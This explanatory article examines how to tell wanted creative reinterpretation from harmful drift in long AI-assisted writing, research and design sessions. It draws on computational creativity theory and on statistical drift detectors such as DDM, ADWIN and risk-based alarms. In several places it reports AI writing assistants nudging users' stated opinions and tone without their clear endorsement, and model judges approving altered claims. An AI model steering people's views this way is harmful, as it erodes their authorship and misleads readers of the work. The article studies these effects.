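# Telling creative reinterpretation apart from harmful drift in open-ended AI work

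## What are creative reinterpretation and harmful drift?

When people write, do research or design with an AI system over many rounds, the work tends to move away from where it began. The change is creative reinterpretation if the person responsible for the work wants it, or would approve of it on seeing it clearly. It is harmful drift if the work loses something that person wanted to keep, often in steps too small for anyone to notice. Telling the two apart is a practical problem for people who build writing assistants, research tools and design software, because a safeguard against harmful drift can easily hinder creative reinterpretation.

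Suppose a writer asks an AI for a short story about the grief of a lighthouse keeper who still lights the lamp after his wife has drowned. The AI revises the story over twelve rounds at the writer's request. In the final draft, only one sentence mentions the wife, and the rest is about how the keeper finds a hidden cargo, outwits some smugglers and makes a friend, ending on a bright morning.

Suppose that in round four the AI put a locked chest in the boathouse, and the writer liked it better than anything in the first draft, so she gave up the elegy and built the story around the chest. Suppose instead that she meant to read the story at a memorial. She asked for a quicker middle, then for someone the keeper could talk to, then for a slightly less bleak last line, and each time she read only the paragraphs that had changed. She never decided to give up the grief. Even if the first and twelfth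 drafts were word for word the same in both cases, the change would be a discovery in the first case and a loss in the second.

### What happens over twelve rounds

The AI in the example is a large language model, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as a model trained on large amounts of text to perform language tasks such as generating or summarising text. Each request the writer types is a prompt, and the model works from that prompt plus the conversation so far. Its context window is all the text it can refer to while producing a reply. *Context windows*, a page in Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models, compares the window to working memory and gives its size as up to a million tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Twelve drafts of a short story fit easily, but accuracy and recall fall as the window fills. When a long conversation nears the limit,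 the system can replace its earlier parts with a summary, which may shorten or omit a requirement from the first round.

An AI agent uses tools and carries out complex tasks with little or no human oversight, less than a chat assistant has. An agent told to research, outline and draft the lighthouse story could make a dozen plot decisions before the writer read a line.

### Departures and reference points

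A departure is any difference, good or bad, between the current work and its reference point. The reference point is the text, goal or brief that someone compares the work with. A brief is the stated purpose and requirements. People can reasonably pick different reference points, such as the first version, the latest stated version, or the one the person would endorse. The smuggler story is a large departure from the request in round one, but it may not depart at all from what the writer asked for in round eleven.

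Creative reinterpretation is a departure that the person responsible wants, or would endorse after being shown what changed. Harmful drift loses something that person wanted to keep, and they would not endorse it. Approval given without a clear view of the change doesn't count as endorsement. What gets lost is usually a commitment, meaning a particular claim, requirement or feature that must stay unless someone decides to change it. In the memorial reading, the commitment is to keep the wife's death at the centre of the story.

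The words "would endorse" are there because people often start without knowing what they want. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoverLLM*, describe a user who asks for a personal essay about a hard lesson. The first draft feels too neutral, the next too emotional, the revision too distant. Several turns later the user realises that the essay should be emotionally restrained but still personally revealing. Asking about tone at the outset would have got nowhere, because the user had no answer yet. Kim and colleagues model this as a set of intents $I_t$ that can only grow from turn to turn:

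$$I_0 \subseteq I_1 \subseteq \dots \subseteq I_T$$

On this model, the final essay can differ greatly from the first draft and still satisfy everything in the original request. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the model doesn't cover users who abandon an earlier wish. They also note that the assistant has more influence over which intents form when the user starts with no direction. This complicates any definition that relies on the user's endorsement, because the AI may have helped shape the taste by which the user judges its work.

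### Other meanings of "drift"

Researchers use "drift" to mean several different things, some of them nearly opposite. *Enactive Drift Regulation and the Emergence Machine* (2026) notes that the term rarely has a precise or unified meaning, and recommends interpreting drift rather than eliminating it. In machine learning, concept drift is a change over time in the data, or in the relation between inputs and correct answers. Creativity theory uses a separate term, aberration, for when a creative system produces something outside the current rules of a kind of work.

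*Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) comes nearest to the everyday sense of drift. It defines "context drift" as "a slow erosion of intent", as when a summariser gradually loses the tone the user requested. In one test, a model is first instructed to write formally in exactly three bullet points, and later messages push it to be more conversational. The model succeeds if it keeps to the original instructions. This is a fair test of steadiness, but a real user who asks for more conversational text may have changed their mind. Reminders of the goal reduced divergence in the paper's experiments. In real use, a reminder of a goal the user has dropped would bring back stale intent, meaning a replaced wish that still shapes the output.

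*ConvoDrift* (Kotalawala, Dilranga and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, uses the label "drift" for turns in its 15,727 conversations where the user asks for a change of style or tone. It does not apply the label to a slide in tone that nobody requested.

A third usage appears in *Evaluating LLMs on Conversational Text-to-SQL under Chain Ambiguity and Intent Drift* (2026), a benchmark for systems that turn conversation into database queries. There it is the user who drifts, by withdrawing or replacing an earlier commitment. If $S_{\text{pre}}$ is the set of commitments before a turn and $S_{\text{post}}$ the set after it, drift has occurred exactly when

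$$S_{\text{pre}} \nsubseteq S_{\text{post}}$$

Kim and colleagues exclude exactly this case. The writer who gave up her elegy for the chest is also an example of it, and an AI that followed her was doing its job.

The broadest proposal comes from a researcher of human-AI co-creation. Davis (2026), in *Interaction-Centered Intelligence*, treats "interactional drift" as a family of seven problems in long collaborations:

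- participatory drift, in which one partner comes to dominate
- coordination drift, in which timing and alignment break down
- conceptual drift, in which the partners' goals or meanings diverge
- temporal drift, or instability across a long history
- interaction rigidity, in which the exchange becomes repetitive
- repair drift, in which the partners fail to recover from misunderstandings
- coherence drift, an accumulated decline across several of these dimensions

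The taxonomy usefully includes rigidity, which counts too little movement as a failure. But it mostly describes how well the collaboration is working, and a collaboration can run smoothly while the work departs from its brief, as it did for the memorial writer, who never objected to a draft. The taxonomy is also still a proposal. Davis reports no measurements of the seven forms, presents the link between drift and breakdown as a hypothesis for others to test, and calls the framework partly theoretical.

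### Five questions about one change

Much of the confusion comes from treating five questions as one: how large a change is, what direction it takes, who chose it, whether anyone noticed it, and whether the result is better.

Size is the easiest to compute. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model assigns to a text, and a small distance between two embeddings suggests that the texts are closely related (OpenAI, *Vector embeddings*). The grieving keeper and the smugglers would presumably be some distance apart in both histories. But harm doesn't correspond to size. *Same Change, Different Meaning* (Kaliutau, 2026) describes a passage that says a mineral inclusion holds "roughly" 1.5 percent water by weight. An AI editor replaces "roughly" with "exactly", adding a precision that nobody measured. If the real figure were 1.49 percent, the original sentence would still be true and the edited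 one would be false.

Comparing many texts can reveal a shared direction of change that no single text shows. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) compares revisions of essays and finds that language models shift the meaning further than people do, and in a common direction, while people's changes vary. Some of that shift is towards cheerfulness. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had 1,501 British adults write paragraphs of political opinion and then edit AI versions until these reflected their views. Readers who did not know which was which rated the AI-assisted paragraphs 9.1 points more hopeful and 3.7 points less angry on a 100-point scale. A story that moves from grief to hope fits the pattern, although the study tested opinion paragraphs rather than fiction. A general tendency also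 can't establish whether a particular writer wanted a happy ending.

It is harder than it looks to tell whether a writer chose a change. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who had written about social media with an assistant that suggested sentences as they typed, and analysed logs from 1,291 writing sessions. The researchers had set the assistant to take sides. It ran on an older, GPT-3-based model, so the study is better evidence of how the influence works than of how strong it is today. Writers felt in control because they could reject or edit any suggestion, but they couldn't choose which ideas the assistant suggested, and its favoured topics turned up in their essays. One participant had planned to dwell on the positives but accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong", and so chose the new essay only in a limited sense.

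Whether the writer notices the change is a separate question. Another participant told Bhat and colleagues that they had deviated from their original neutral stance and were "fine with it". That looks much more like creative reinterpretation, even though the AI started the shift. Knowing that AI tends to change things in general may do little, though. In a follow-up with 669 writers, Röttger and colleagues displayed warnings, some of which said that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme. The warnings had no reliable effect on how often people edited the AI's paragraph or preferred it to their own. A general warning doesn't show a writer what changed in her own paragraph, so accepting the AI's version after seeing one falls short of endorsement as defined above.

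Whether the result is better is a separate question. In the main study by Röttger and colleagues, writers edited the AI paragraph only 23% of the time and preferred it to their own in 63% of cases. They welcomed the idea of AI making them clearer, but most did not want it to make their political stance seem more extreme, which it did. The smuggler story may also be better by any editor's standard and still be useless at the memorial.

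### False alarms and misses

A test for harmful drift can block a change that the person wanted (a false alarm) or let a harmful change through (a miss). Making a test stricter usually reduces misses but increases false alarms, so judging a test requires counting both.

Many current tests rely on a model judge, a language model used to grade or compare outputs. Kaliutau tested four of them on 80 passages, each with one planted change of certainty, frequency or precision. The judges saw each passage in two versions, one otherwise untouched and one with the surrounding prose reworded but the altered sentence kept verbatim, and should have rejected both. DeepSeek V4 Flash wrongly approved 12 of 73 untouched passages and 60 of 77 reworded ones, and the other three judges erred in the same direction. In one case DeepSeek's explanation mentioned a "minor 'often' to 'always' shift", but it approved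 the passage anyway. The rewording often introduced other possible shifts in meaning, so the new phrasing alone may not explain the additional errors.

The judges did much better with a short checklist covering qualifications, frequency and scope. Three of the four then approved at most one altered passage each, while Gemma 4 31B still approved 19 of 80. There is less evidence on false alarms. With the checklist, GLM 5.3 Flash rejected 8 of 77 harmless versions that differed from the source only in a heading. Kaliutau did not include complete, faithful rewrites among the harmless versions, so the experiment doesn't show how many good revisions judges using the checklist would reject.

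How much harm each error does depends on the work. For the writer who loved the chest, a false alarm in round four might have ended the story she came to want, and people soon switch off a tool that interrupts every invention. A miss would leave the other writer telling the wrong story at the memorial, unless she notices in time and has kept her earlier drafts.

In research, harmful drift that goes unnoticed spreads further, because other people cite "exactly 1.5 percent" and build on it without ever seeing that the original said "roughly". Kaliutau points to a 2014 study of health news in which 81% of stories overstated a causal claim when the university's press release had done so, against 18% when the release had not. A false alarm, in which a useful change of direction is mistaken for drift, is harder to see afterwards. If a scientist finds an anomaly and wants to change the question,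 but a tool designed to keep to the original plan steers the work back, the anomaly stays unexplained and there is no record of what it would have led to.

In design, a mistake also becomes expensive to correct once manufacturing starts. Suppose a client asks for an armchair that someone with weak knees can get out of. Over many rounds of AI sketches, the chair gets better looking but its seat drops by ten centimetres, which makes it harder to get out of. The factory may have cut its tools before anyone notices. But suppose one of the sketches had shown a rail fixed beside the person's existing chair. A test that compares every sketch with the words "design an armchair" would reject the rail, and the client might never learn that it would have solved the problem.

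## How does creativity theory judge a departure from the rules?

The client asked for an armchair, so the rail fixed beside the chair breaks a rule, but it may still be the best idea anyone had. Computational creativity, the study of systems that behave in ways people would call creative in a human, has a theory for such cases. The philosopher Margaret Boden supplied the main ideas, and Geraint Wiggins later formalized them, treating whether an idea fits the rules and whether it is good as separate questions.

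### Exploring the rules and changing them

Boden (2009), in *Computer Models of Creativity*, describes three ways of reaching a new and valuable idea. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as when William Harvey described the heart as a pump. Exploratory creativity means finding out what the mostly unwritten rules of a conceptual space allow. A conceptual space is an accepted style of thinking, such as a theory of molecules, a school of painting or a national cuisine. Transformational creativity means altering or dropping one of these rules, which makes possible ideas that nobody could have had before. In Boden's example, chemists had assumed that organic molecules were strings of carbon atoms until Friedrich von Kekulé proposed that benzene was a ring, which opened up aromatic chemistry.

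The line between exploring and transforming isn't sharp. Even a trivial change of rule allows something that was impossible before, so somebody has to decide whether the change is superficial or fundamental. Boden noted in *Creativity and artificial intelligence* (1998) that this decision is easier when the space is better defined. A story about a grieving lighthouse keeper is not a well-defined space, so adding a locked chest in the boathouse could be a small change to an elegy or could turn it into a different kind of story.

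Researchers also disagree about which systems count as transformationally creative. *Evaluating AI Musical Creativity* (2026) argues that a system by Hung and Choy falls short of the transformational creativity claimed for it because it recombines users' inputs by fixed rules. *On the Creativity of AI Agents* (2026) calls testing for transformational creativity an open and "potentially unsolvable" problem.

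The AI researcher Alan Bundy drew a comparison with rugby in a comment on Boden's essay in the National Humanities Center's *Can computer models help us to understand human creativity?* (2010). Rugby players look for new tactics within the laws of the game, while the International Rugby Board changes the laws to make the game safer or more fun to watch. But the board is exploring too, because it searches possible sets of laws for ones that serve those aims. Wiggins builds on the same idea and treats transformation as exploration one level up. Boden replied that exploration and transformation still differ, because an explorer leaves all the starting rules unchanged.

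### Four components and three verdicts

Wiggins (2006), in *A preliminary framework for description, analysis and comparison of creative systems*, describes a creative system with four main components:

- $U$, the universe, contains every possible idea, finished or unfinished, including those that nobody would accept.
- $R$ is the set of rules for what counts as valid. The ideas in $U$ that satisfy $R$ make up the conceptual space, $C$.
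- $T$ is the technique by which a particular creator gets from the ideas at hand to new ones.
- $E$ is the set of evaluation rules, which determine how good an idea is.

People working in the same field largely share the rules $R$, but each person has their own technique $T$. An expert organist harmonising a chorale at sight in the style of Bach follows the same rules of harmony as a student struggling to do it for the first time, but their techniques are very different. Wiggins also insists that the evaluation $E$ be independent of $R$, because if only ideas that follow the rules could score well, no departure from the rules would be worth keeping.

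Nothing guarantees that a technique will stay inside the rules. Wiggins's term for straying outside them is aberration, a deliberately negative word that reflects the hostility with which the art world often meets a change of style. If $X$ is the set of everything the technique can reach, then the aberrant ideas $B$ and the valued ones among them, $V$, are

$$B = X \setminus C, \qquad V = \{\, b \in B : b \text{ is valuable according to } E \,\}$$

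Aberration occurs whenever $B$ has anything in it. Wiggins distinguishes three cases and suggests a response to each.

| Aberration | Condition | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | $V = B$ | Widen $R$ to take in everything in $B$ |
| Productive | $V$ is some of $B$, but not all | Widen $R$ just enough to admit $V$, and change $T$ so that it stops producing the rest |
| Pointless | $V = \varnothing$ | Leave $R$ alone and change $T$ |

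These repairs have side effects. A wider $R$ may let in other ideas or shut out existing ones, and a new $T$ may lose valued ideas or stray in a new direction. If $R$ records an agreement among several people, they have to agree to any change. Wiggins also warns that simply training $T$ to match $R$ could restrict the system's creative capability. The same warning applies to any safeguard against drift that pulls each output back towards the brief.

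Sometimes departing from the rules is the only way to get anything good. Wiggins calls it conceptual uninspiration when no idea within the rules has any value. The remedies are to change $R$, change $E$, or allow aberration. If no armchair could have helped the person with weak knees, every sketch that kept to the brief would have been useless.

### Ten ideas for one scene

Suppose the rules of the lighthouse story say that every scene must belong to an elegy for the keeper's wife. The AI comes up with ten ideas for the next scene, and six fit. The other four are a locked chest in the boathouse, an ambush by smugglers, a talking seal and a village baking contest. So $X$ has ten members and $B$ has four.

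The writer who loved the chest can't stand the other three ideas, so for her $V$ contains only the chest, and the aberration is productive. Wiggins would loosen the rules to allow a mystery in an elegy, and adjust the technique so that it stops producing talking seals.

The writer who will read the story at a memorial values none of the four ideas. Under her evaluation rules, $B$ is the same as before but $V$ is empty, so the aberration is pointless. The rules stay as they are, and the technique changes so that the chest doesn't come up again. An editor collecting adventure stories for children might like all four ideas, which would make the aberration perfect and call for much wider rules.

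The ten ideas, the rules and the technique are the same in all three cases. Only $E$ differs, and it changes both the verdict and the recommended repair. A program that compares drafts with the brief can at best work out $B$, and it can't reach a verdict without knowing whose evaluation applies. For Wiggins, that is whatever audience the creator is playing to, which could be the writer, her editor or the people at the memorial. Telling reinterpretation from drift requires the $E$ of the person responsible for the work.

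Even with the right $E$, the scheme misses some harmful drift, because people rarely write down every commitment and a work can drift harmfully without breaking a written rule. If $R$ says only that the work must be a short story about a lighthouse keeper, the smuggler story satisfies it. $B$ is then empty and there is no aberration to judge, even though the wife has almost disappeared from the story. The edit that changed "roughly 1.5 percent" to "exactly 1.5 percent" also produced a valid sentence.

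The scheme also leaves out loss, because $V$ covers only what is good about the new ideas and not what they displaced. Under Wiggins's minimal test, a change of rules is worthwhile if it makes available at least one new idea that $E$ rates as valuable, even if the new rules exclude other good ideas. Anyone using the framework to catch drift would have to put the commitments into $R$ or $E$ explicitly, or keep them apart from the rules that may change, as *Universe of Thoughts* (2025) does with its "immutable requirements".

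### Two partners with different rules

A writer and an AI may use different standards for what is valid and what is good. *Modes for Creative Human-Computer Collaboration* (Kantosalo and Toivonen, 2016) applies Wiggins's framework to a human and a computer who take turns changing a single piece of work. Each partner has a separate universe, rules, evaluation and technique, with $R_h$ standing for the human's rules and $E_c$ for the computer's evaluation. Collaboration can then go wrong in four ways.

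In a universal mismatch, one partner contributes something outside the other's universe. For example, a program that treats a poem as a list of words can't work with a poem whose shape on the page matters. The partners can't repair this during a session, so the computer can only skip its turn. The designer should have prevented the problem.

In a conceptual mismatch, the partner can process the contribution but doesn't recognise it as valid. For example, the human might write in one metre while the computer accepts only another. The computer can then widen $R_c$ to admit the human's metre. If the human rejects the computer's verse, the computer can narrow $R_c$ or change $T_c$ to avoid producing more like it.

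Artistic disagreement means one partner sees no value in what the other has made. The computer can then revise $E_c$ to fit the human's taste better, or steer its technique towards ideas the human likes. Generative impotence means one partner can't continue from the other's contribution. Going back to an earlier version would let them resume, but Kantosalo and Toivonen note that the pair could get stuck in an endless loop.

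Artistic disagreement is the closest of these to harmful drift, because it can go unnoticed while work continues if nobody evaluates each version before the next is made. Kantosalo and Toivonen observe that the computer could ignore its own evaluation and trust the human's. But if the human trusts the computer in the same way, the two "may soon end up searching areas that are interesting to neither party". Something like this happened to the memorial writer. The AI had only her next request to go on, which looked like approval of the last draft, and she read only the paragraphs that had changed, trusting the rest.

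Kantosalo and Toivonen assume that the partners communicate only through the work, which makes it hard for the human to explain what is wrong. A writer using a chat assistant can tell it that the ending is too cheerful, but she has to notice the problem first.

Kantosalo and Toivonen also contrast pleasing agents, which conform to the human's rules and tastes, with provoking agents, which defend their own. Tanagra, a program for designing game levels, is on the pleasing side because it can't change anything the human has placed. They knew of no provoking systems in 2016. They suggest a pleasing agent for someone who wants to express a personal style and a provoking one for someone who wants varied ideas, and generally recommend a balance. Neither kind protects much against drift. A pleasing AI gave the memorial writer every change she asked for, and a provoking one might have introduced the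 smugglers sooner.

### When the standards themselves change

All of these verdicts depend on holding $E$ fixed while $R$ and $T$ change. This works well in Wiggins's reading of the benzene story. Kekulé's ring broke the rule that molecules were strings, but chemists already judged theories by whether they explained the data, regardless of the molecule's shape, and the new rules did better by that standard. Lahikainen, Ady and Guckelsberger (2024) make the assumption explicit in *Creativity and Markov Decision Processes*, where they count a transformation as valuable if it admits new ideas that score well under a fixed evaluation function.

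Standards in the arts are less steady. In the essay for the National Humanities Center, Boden points out that aesthetic values are hard to put into words, vary between cultures and change over time. New work can be so shocking that even fellow artists struggle to see value in it. Her 2009 article names two people whose contemporaries failed to appreciate them: Ignaz Semmelweis, who said that doctors could prevent puerperal fever by washing their hands, and Vincent van Gogh, who sold one painting in his lifetime.

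Doctors presumably already wanted mothers to survive before Semmelweis, so he was right by their own $E$ and they misjudged the evidence. Van Gogh's contemporaries may have applied their standards correctly, and later viewers had different standards.

Wiggins's framework allows for people with different evaluation rules, which is how it accounts for composers who kept to tonal harmony long after modernism arrived. But Wiggins left the question of how new ideas change those rules for future work.

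The difficulty shows up as soon as one person's standards move. Let $E_1$ be the writer's evaluation in round one, when she wanted an elegy and nothing else, and $E_{12}$ her evaluation in round twelve, when she loves the chest. For the same four ideas outside the rules,

$$V_1 = \varnothing, \qquad V_{12} = \{\text{chest}\}$$

Judged by $E_1$, the aberration is pointless and the AI should stop suggesting chests. But always using the person's earlier standards would block every real change of taste. Judged by $E_{12}$, the aberration is productive and the rules should widen. Always using the later standards, though, would justify anything the person has got used to, even if the AI's own suggestions persuaded them. The framework has no rule for choosing between $E_1$ and $E_{12}$.

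Moving up to Wiggins's higher level doesn't settle a dispute between $E_1$ and $E_{12}$, because a change of $R$ or $T$ is rated there by whether it yields ideas that $E$ values. The rugby board can compare old laws with new ones because it judges both by safety and appeal, which stay fixed. Choosing between $E_1$ and $E_{12}$ would take a standard for judging standards, and the same difficulty would return if the writer changed her mind about that standard.

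It may also be impossible to tell from the drafts whether her standards changed, because the same chest could appear either way. Perhaps she had always wanted a story that would surprise her, so the chest gave her what she already wanted and only $R$ changed. Or perhaps she first wanted grief in the story and later stopped wanting it, in which case her standards did change. Wiggins makes a similar point about changes to $R$ and $T$, which an outside observer often couldn't tell apart.

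### What later formal work adds

Ritchie's *A closer look at creativity as search* (2012) rebuilds the framework around two scores between 0 and 1, one for how normal an idea is for its kind and one for how valuable it is. Wiggins had also used such scores, but turned them into a yes or no at 0.5. The choice of cut-off can change how an aberration is classified. Suppose the chest scores 0.45 for belonging in an elegy. With the cut-off at 0.5, it lies outside the rules, and the writer who loves it has a productive aberration. If the cut-off drops to 0.4, the chest becomes valid. The only ideas still outside the rules are the three she dislikes, so the aberration is now pointless, even though her ten ideas and her opinions of them haven't changed.

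One of Ritchie's measures is the share of untypical items that are good. In the example, it is one in four for the writer who likes the chest, zero for the memorial writer and four in four for the children's editor. Ritchie presents such figures as a profile of a system's behaviour, and they need not measure its success. They can be based on the system's own scores or on independent ones, such as human judgements. Only the independent scores are much use to someone worried about drift, since an AI's high scores for its own departures don't show that the writer would endorse them.

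Ritchie's higher-level search covers whole systems, including their value scores, so the mathematics does allow for changes of standard. It is less clear how to score the candidate systems. Ritchie suggests that measures like the one above could do this, using the system's internal scores. But if those scores are the candidate's own, a system that rates everything highly would get the highest score.

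Lahikainen and colleagues connect the theory to Markov decision processes, the usual mathematical model of an agent that acts step by step. The agent is in a state $s$, picks an action $a$ according to its policy $\pi$, lands in a new state $s'$ with some probability and receives a reward. They list eleven possible ways of matching this model to the creativity framework and work through three. In one of these, an idea corresponds to a single step, and its validity is the probability of that step:

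$$p = \pi(a \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s, a)$$

Steps with a probability above a threshold $\alpha$ make up the conceptual space. A step at or below the threshold is an aberration, and its reward determines whether it has value. A program could measure aberration defined this way, but the definition replaces "against the rules" with "unusual for this agent". If an AI adds a chest to a story 2% of the time and a hopeful ending 60% of the time, then with a threshold of 5% only the chest counts as an aberration, and a habitual slide towards cheerfulness would never count.

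Another of the three versions treats a whole sequence of steps as the idea and multiplies the probabilities together. Twelve steps with a probability of 0.7 each give

$$0.7^{12} \approx 0.014$$

With the same 5% threshold, the sequence is an aberration even though no single step is. This could help detect drift that builds up gradually, but under a fixed threshold almost any session becomes an aberration if it goes on long enough. In the remaining version, where ideas are states, aberration is impossible because the agent can't leave its state space, so the choice of mapping can determine whether there is any aberration to judge.

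*Towards a Formal Creativity Theory* (Espírito Santo, Wiggins and Cardoso, 2024) examines how a learner's rules change with experience. In its example, a record-shop assistant tries to work out what a customer means by "grey music" from the songs she names. A song is transformative if hearing it changes the assistant's hypothesis. The paper proves that novelty is neither sufficient nor necessary for this. A stubborn assistant can hear a new song and keep the same hypothesis, while another can change the hypothesis on hearing an old song again. Novelty is always necessary for learners who ignore order and repetition, but people don't seem to ignore them. A writer might reject a hopeful ending four times and accept it on the fifth, and a detector that checks only for novel content would miss this change in her rules.

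*Transformational Creativity in Science* (Schapiro, Black and Varshney, 2025) represents a scientific conceptual space as a graph of rules that depend on one another. The transformative potential of a rule is the number of other rules that depend on it. Schapiro, Black and Varshney prove that the highest potential always belongs to an axiom, a rule that depends on no others. Changing Euclid's parallel postulate, for instance, also changes what follows about the angles of a triangle. A researcher could use such a graph to see how far a proposed change would spread before approving it, but not to judge whether the change is good.

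None of this settles what to do when $E$ changes. Espírito Santo and colleagues plan to study learners that revise their evaluation rules along with their other rules, but have not done so yet. An earlier model by Colin and colleagues, which Lahikainen and colleagues discuss, lets a higher level replace the function that scores an agent's results. It rates each replacement by how well it helps to solve the problem at hand, so the problem serves as the fixed standard. In robot control, the application Colin and colleagues had in mind, the problem can stay the same throughout, but a writer who is still deciding what her story is for may not have a fixed problem.

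## What can drift detection in data streams contribute?

Engineers who maintain prediction models face a version of this problem, but they have a firmer standard for judging it. A model that filters spam or forecasts electricity prices works on a data stream, a sequence of cases that arrive one after another, and someone eventually finds out whether each prediction was right. Statisticians have worked out when to raise an alarm about such a model and how to limit false alarms. Their methods can be exact because they rely on correct answers, so they are hard to apply to a short story, which has no correct answer to check against.

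### Changed inputs and changed answers

Let $X$ be the inputs a model receives and $y$ the correct answers. $P(X)$ describes how often each kind of input occurs, and $P(y \mid X)$ how likely each answer is to be correct for a given input.

In December, a spam filter receives many more messages about parcels, so $P(X)$ changes, but any particular message is as likely to be spam as it was in June. Then fraudsters start copying a courier's standard notice word for word. A message with that text used to be genuine but is now probably spam, so $P(y \mid X)$ has changed.

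In *Time to Retrain?*, Pham, Premkumar and colleagues (2024) call a change in $P(X)$ alone data drift and a change in $P(y \mid X)$ alone concept drift. Other researchers use "concept drift" for both. Many detectors monitor only the inputs so that they don't need correct answers. As Pham and colleagues point out, these detectors can't reliably find a change in $P(y \mid X)$ when $P(X)$ stays the same, so they would miss the copied courier notices.

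A writer can also change her mind without changing her prompt. Suppose she types "make the next scene stronger" in round two and again in round eleven. In round two the right response deepens the keeper's grief, and in round eleven it brings the smugglers to the door. A program that monitored only her prompts would not detect the change.

### DDM and ADWIN

Detectors that track a model's mistakes are the most widely studied and applied kind, according to the survey *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026). A classic example is the Drift Detection Method, or DDM, which Gama, Medas and colleagues, in *Learning with Drift Detection*, built on a running count of errors. After prediction number $i$, the detector receives the true answer and updates the error rate $p_i$, the share of predictions so far that were wrong. It also computes the standard error, a measure of how much that rate could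 vary by chance:

$$s_i = \sqrt{\frac{p_i(1-p_i)}{i}}$$

If nothing in the world changes, a learning model's error rate should fall or level off. DDM therefore stores the values $p_{\min}$ and $s_{\min}$ from the moment when $p_i + s_i$ was lowest, and compares later values with them:

$$\text{warning: } p_i + s_i \ge p_{\min} + 2s_{\min}, \qquad \text{alarm: } p_i + s_i \ge p_{\min} + 3s_{\min}$$

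Suppose the low point comes after 400 cases, 40 of them wrong. Then $p_{\min}$ is 10% and $s_{\min}$ is $\sqrt{0.1 \times 0.9 / 400} = 0.015$, so the warning level is 13% and the alarm level is 14.5%. If the model gets 25 of the next 100 cases wrong, its overall error rate is 65 in 500, or 13%. Adding the new standard error of about 1.5 points gives 14.5%, which reaches the alarm level.

After an alarm, DDM trains a new model on the cases that have arrived since the warning and discards the older ones. If the error rate falls back after a warning, DDM continues as before. Gama and colleagues tested this on an artificial task in which the rule for classifying coloured shapes changed twice. A neural network finished with an error rate of 35.1% without DDM and 0.2% with it. The benefit depended on the learner. A perceptron, the simplest of the three they tried, did slightly worse with DDM on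 some tasks.

DDM counts errors over the whole period since its last reset, so a long run of good performance delays the alarm. If the model in the example had kept a 10% error rate for 4,000 cases instead of 400, DDM would have taken about 270 cases instead of 100 to raise an alarm after the same jump to 25%.

Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, let the data determine how far back to look. Their detector, ADWIN, keeps a window of recent results, with 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. Each time a result arrives, ADWIN adds it to the window and tries different places to cut the window into an older and a newer part. If the averages of the two parts differ by more than chance would plausibly explain, it drops the older part and reports a change. Otherwise the window keeps growing. For an older part with $n_0$ results, a newer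 part with $n_1$ and a chosen error level $\delta$, the basic threshold is

$$\varepsilon_{\text{cut}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{2m}\ln\frac{4(n_0+n_1)}{\delta}}, \qquad \frac{1}{m} = \frac{1}{n_0} + \frac{1}{n_1}$$

With 400 older results, 100 newer ones and $\delta = 0.05$, the threshold is about 26 percentage points, so the 15-point jump that set off DDM wouldn't be enough yet. The test is cautious, but Bifet and Gavaldà prove bounds on its rates of false alarms and misses, and the user doesn't have to guess how fast the world will change.

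Both detectors discard older data once they find a change. This makes sense for spam, where today's answers are the right ones by definition. But for the lighthouse story, it would mean always using $E_{12}$, the writer's latest standards, instead of $E_1$.

### Why change alone is a poor alarm

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, argue that alarms should separate harmful shifts from benign ones, whatever kind of change caused them. Real data shift all the time, and each unnecessary alarm wastes money and causes delay. In one of their examples, the share of cases belonging to one class falls from 70% to 30%, but the two classes are so easy to tell apart that a model trained on the old mix still does well on the new one.

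People also can't reliably judge harm by looking. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a network on clean images of handwritten digits and then fed it distorted ones. The distortions included drawing a zigzag across the image and shifting the digit's position. The shift looks the mildest to a human, but it was the only distortion that consistently lowered the network's accuracy by more than the allowed amount.

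They also tested an existing method, the conformal test martingale, which accumulates evidence that the data no longer come from one unchanging source. It gave similar readings for a slow benign drift and a slow harmful one. *Interpretable Model Drift Detection* (Panda, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) likewise reports that detectors watching only the inputs produce many false positives. Tracking loss rather than data has precedents, including *Concept Drift Detection Through Resampling*, which defines concept drift as a change in prediction loss.

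This approach is wrong for some jobs. A water company looking for leaks wants to know when pressure readings change, whether or not its forecasting model gets less accurate. *Investigating the Suitability of Concept Drift Detection for Detecting Leakages* (2024) notes that a model's loss can change merely because the mix of cases has changed, and recommends watching the data directly for this kind of monitoring. The right quantity to watch depends on what the alarm is meant to protect. A writer rarely needs protection from change itself, so Podkopaev and Ramdas's argument fits her better.

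### An alarm that allows for repeated checks

The test that Podkopaev and Ramdas propose starts with a loss function $\ell$, a rule that scores how bad each prediction is, for example 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. The risk $R$ is the expected loss. The user also chooses a tolerance $\varepsilon$, the increase in risk that they are prepared to accept. A shift is harmful if

$$R_{\text{now}} > R_{\text{before}} + \varepsilon$$

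Nobody knows either risk exactly, so the test works with cautious estimates of both:

1. From a sample of labelled cases collected before deployment, compute an upper bound $U$ on the old risk.
2. As new cases arrive with their true answers, keep updating a lower bound $L_t$ on the new risk.
3. Raise an alarm as soon as $L_t > U + \varepsilon$.

Suppose a model got 10% of its earlier cases wrong and the uncertainty adds 2.5 points, so $U$ is 12.5%. With a tolerance of 5 points, the alarm sounds when $L_t$ passes 17.5%. An observed error rate of 20% doesn't trigger it while the margin of uncertainty is 4 points, because the new risk could be as low as 16%. If the observed rate is still 20% once more cases have narrowed the margin to 2 points, $L_t$ reaches 18% and the alarm sounds.

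If the risk never rises beyond the tolerance, the probability that the test *ever* raises an alarm is at most $\delta$, a figure the user picks in advance:

$$P(\text{an alarm at any time } t \ge 1) \le \delta$$

The "at any time" requirement is hard to meet because an ordinary statistical test limits false alarms only for a single check, and repeating it after every new case creates more chances for a false alarm. In a simulation by Podkopaev and Ramdas, a standard bound with a 10% error limit stayed within that limit when checked once but quickly exceeded it under continuous monitoring. Their own bounds hold at all times simultaneously, so users can check as often as they like.

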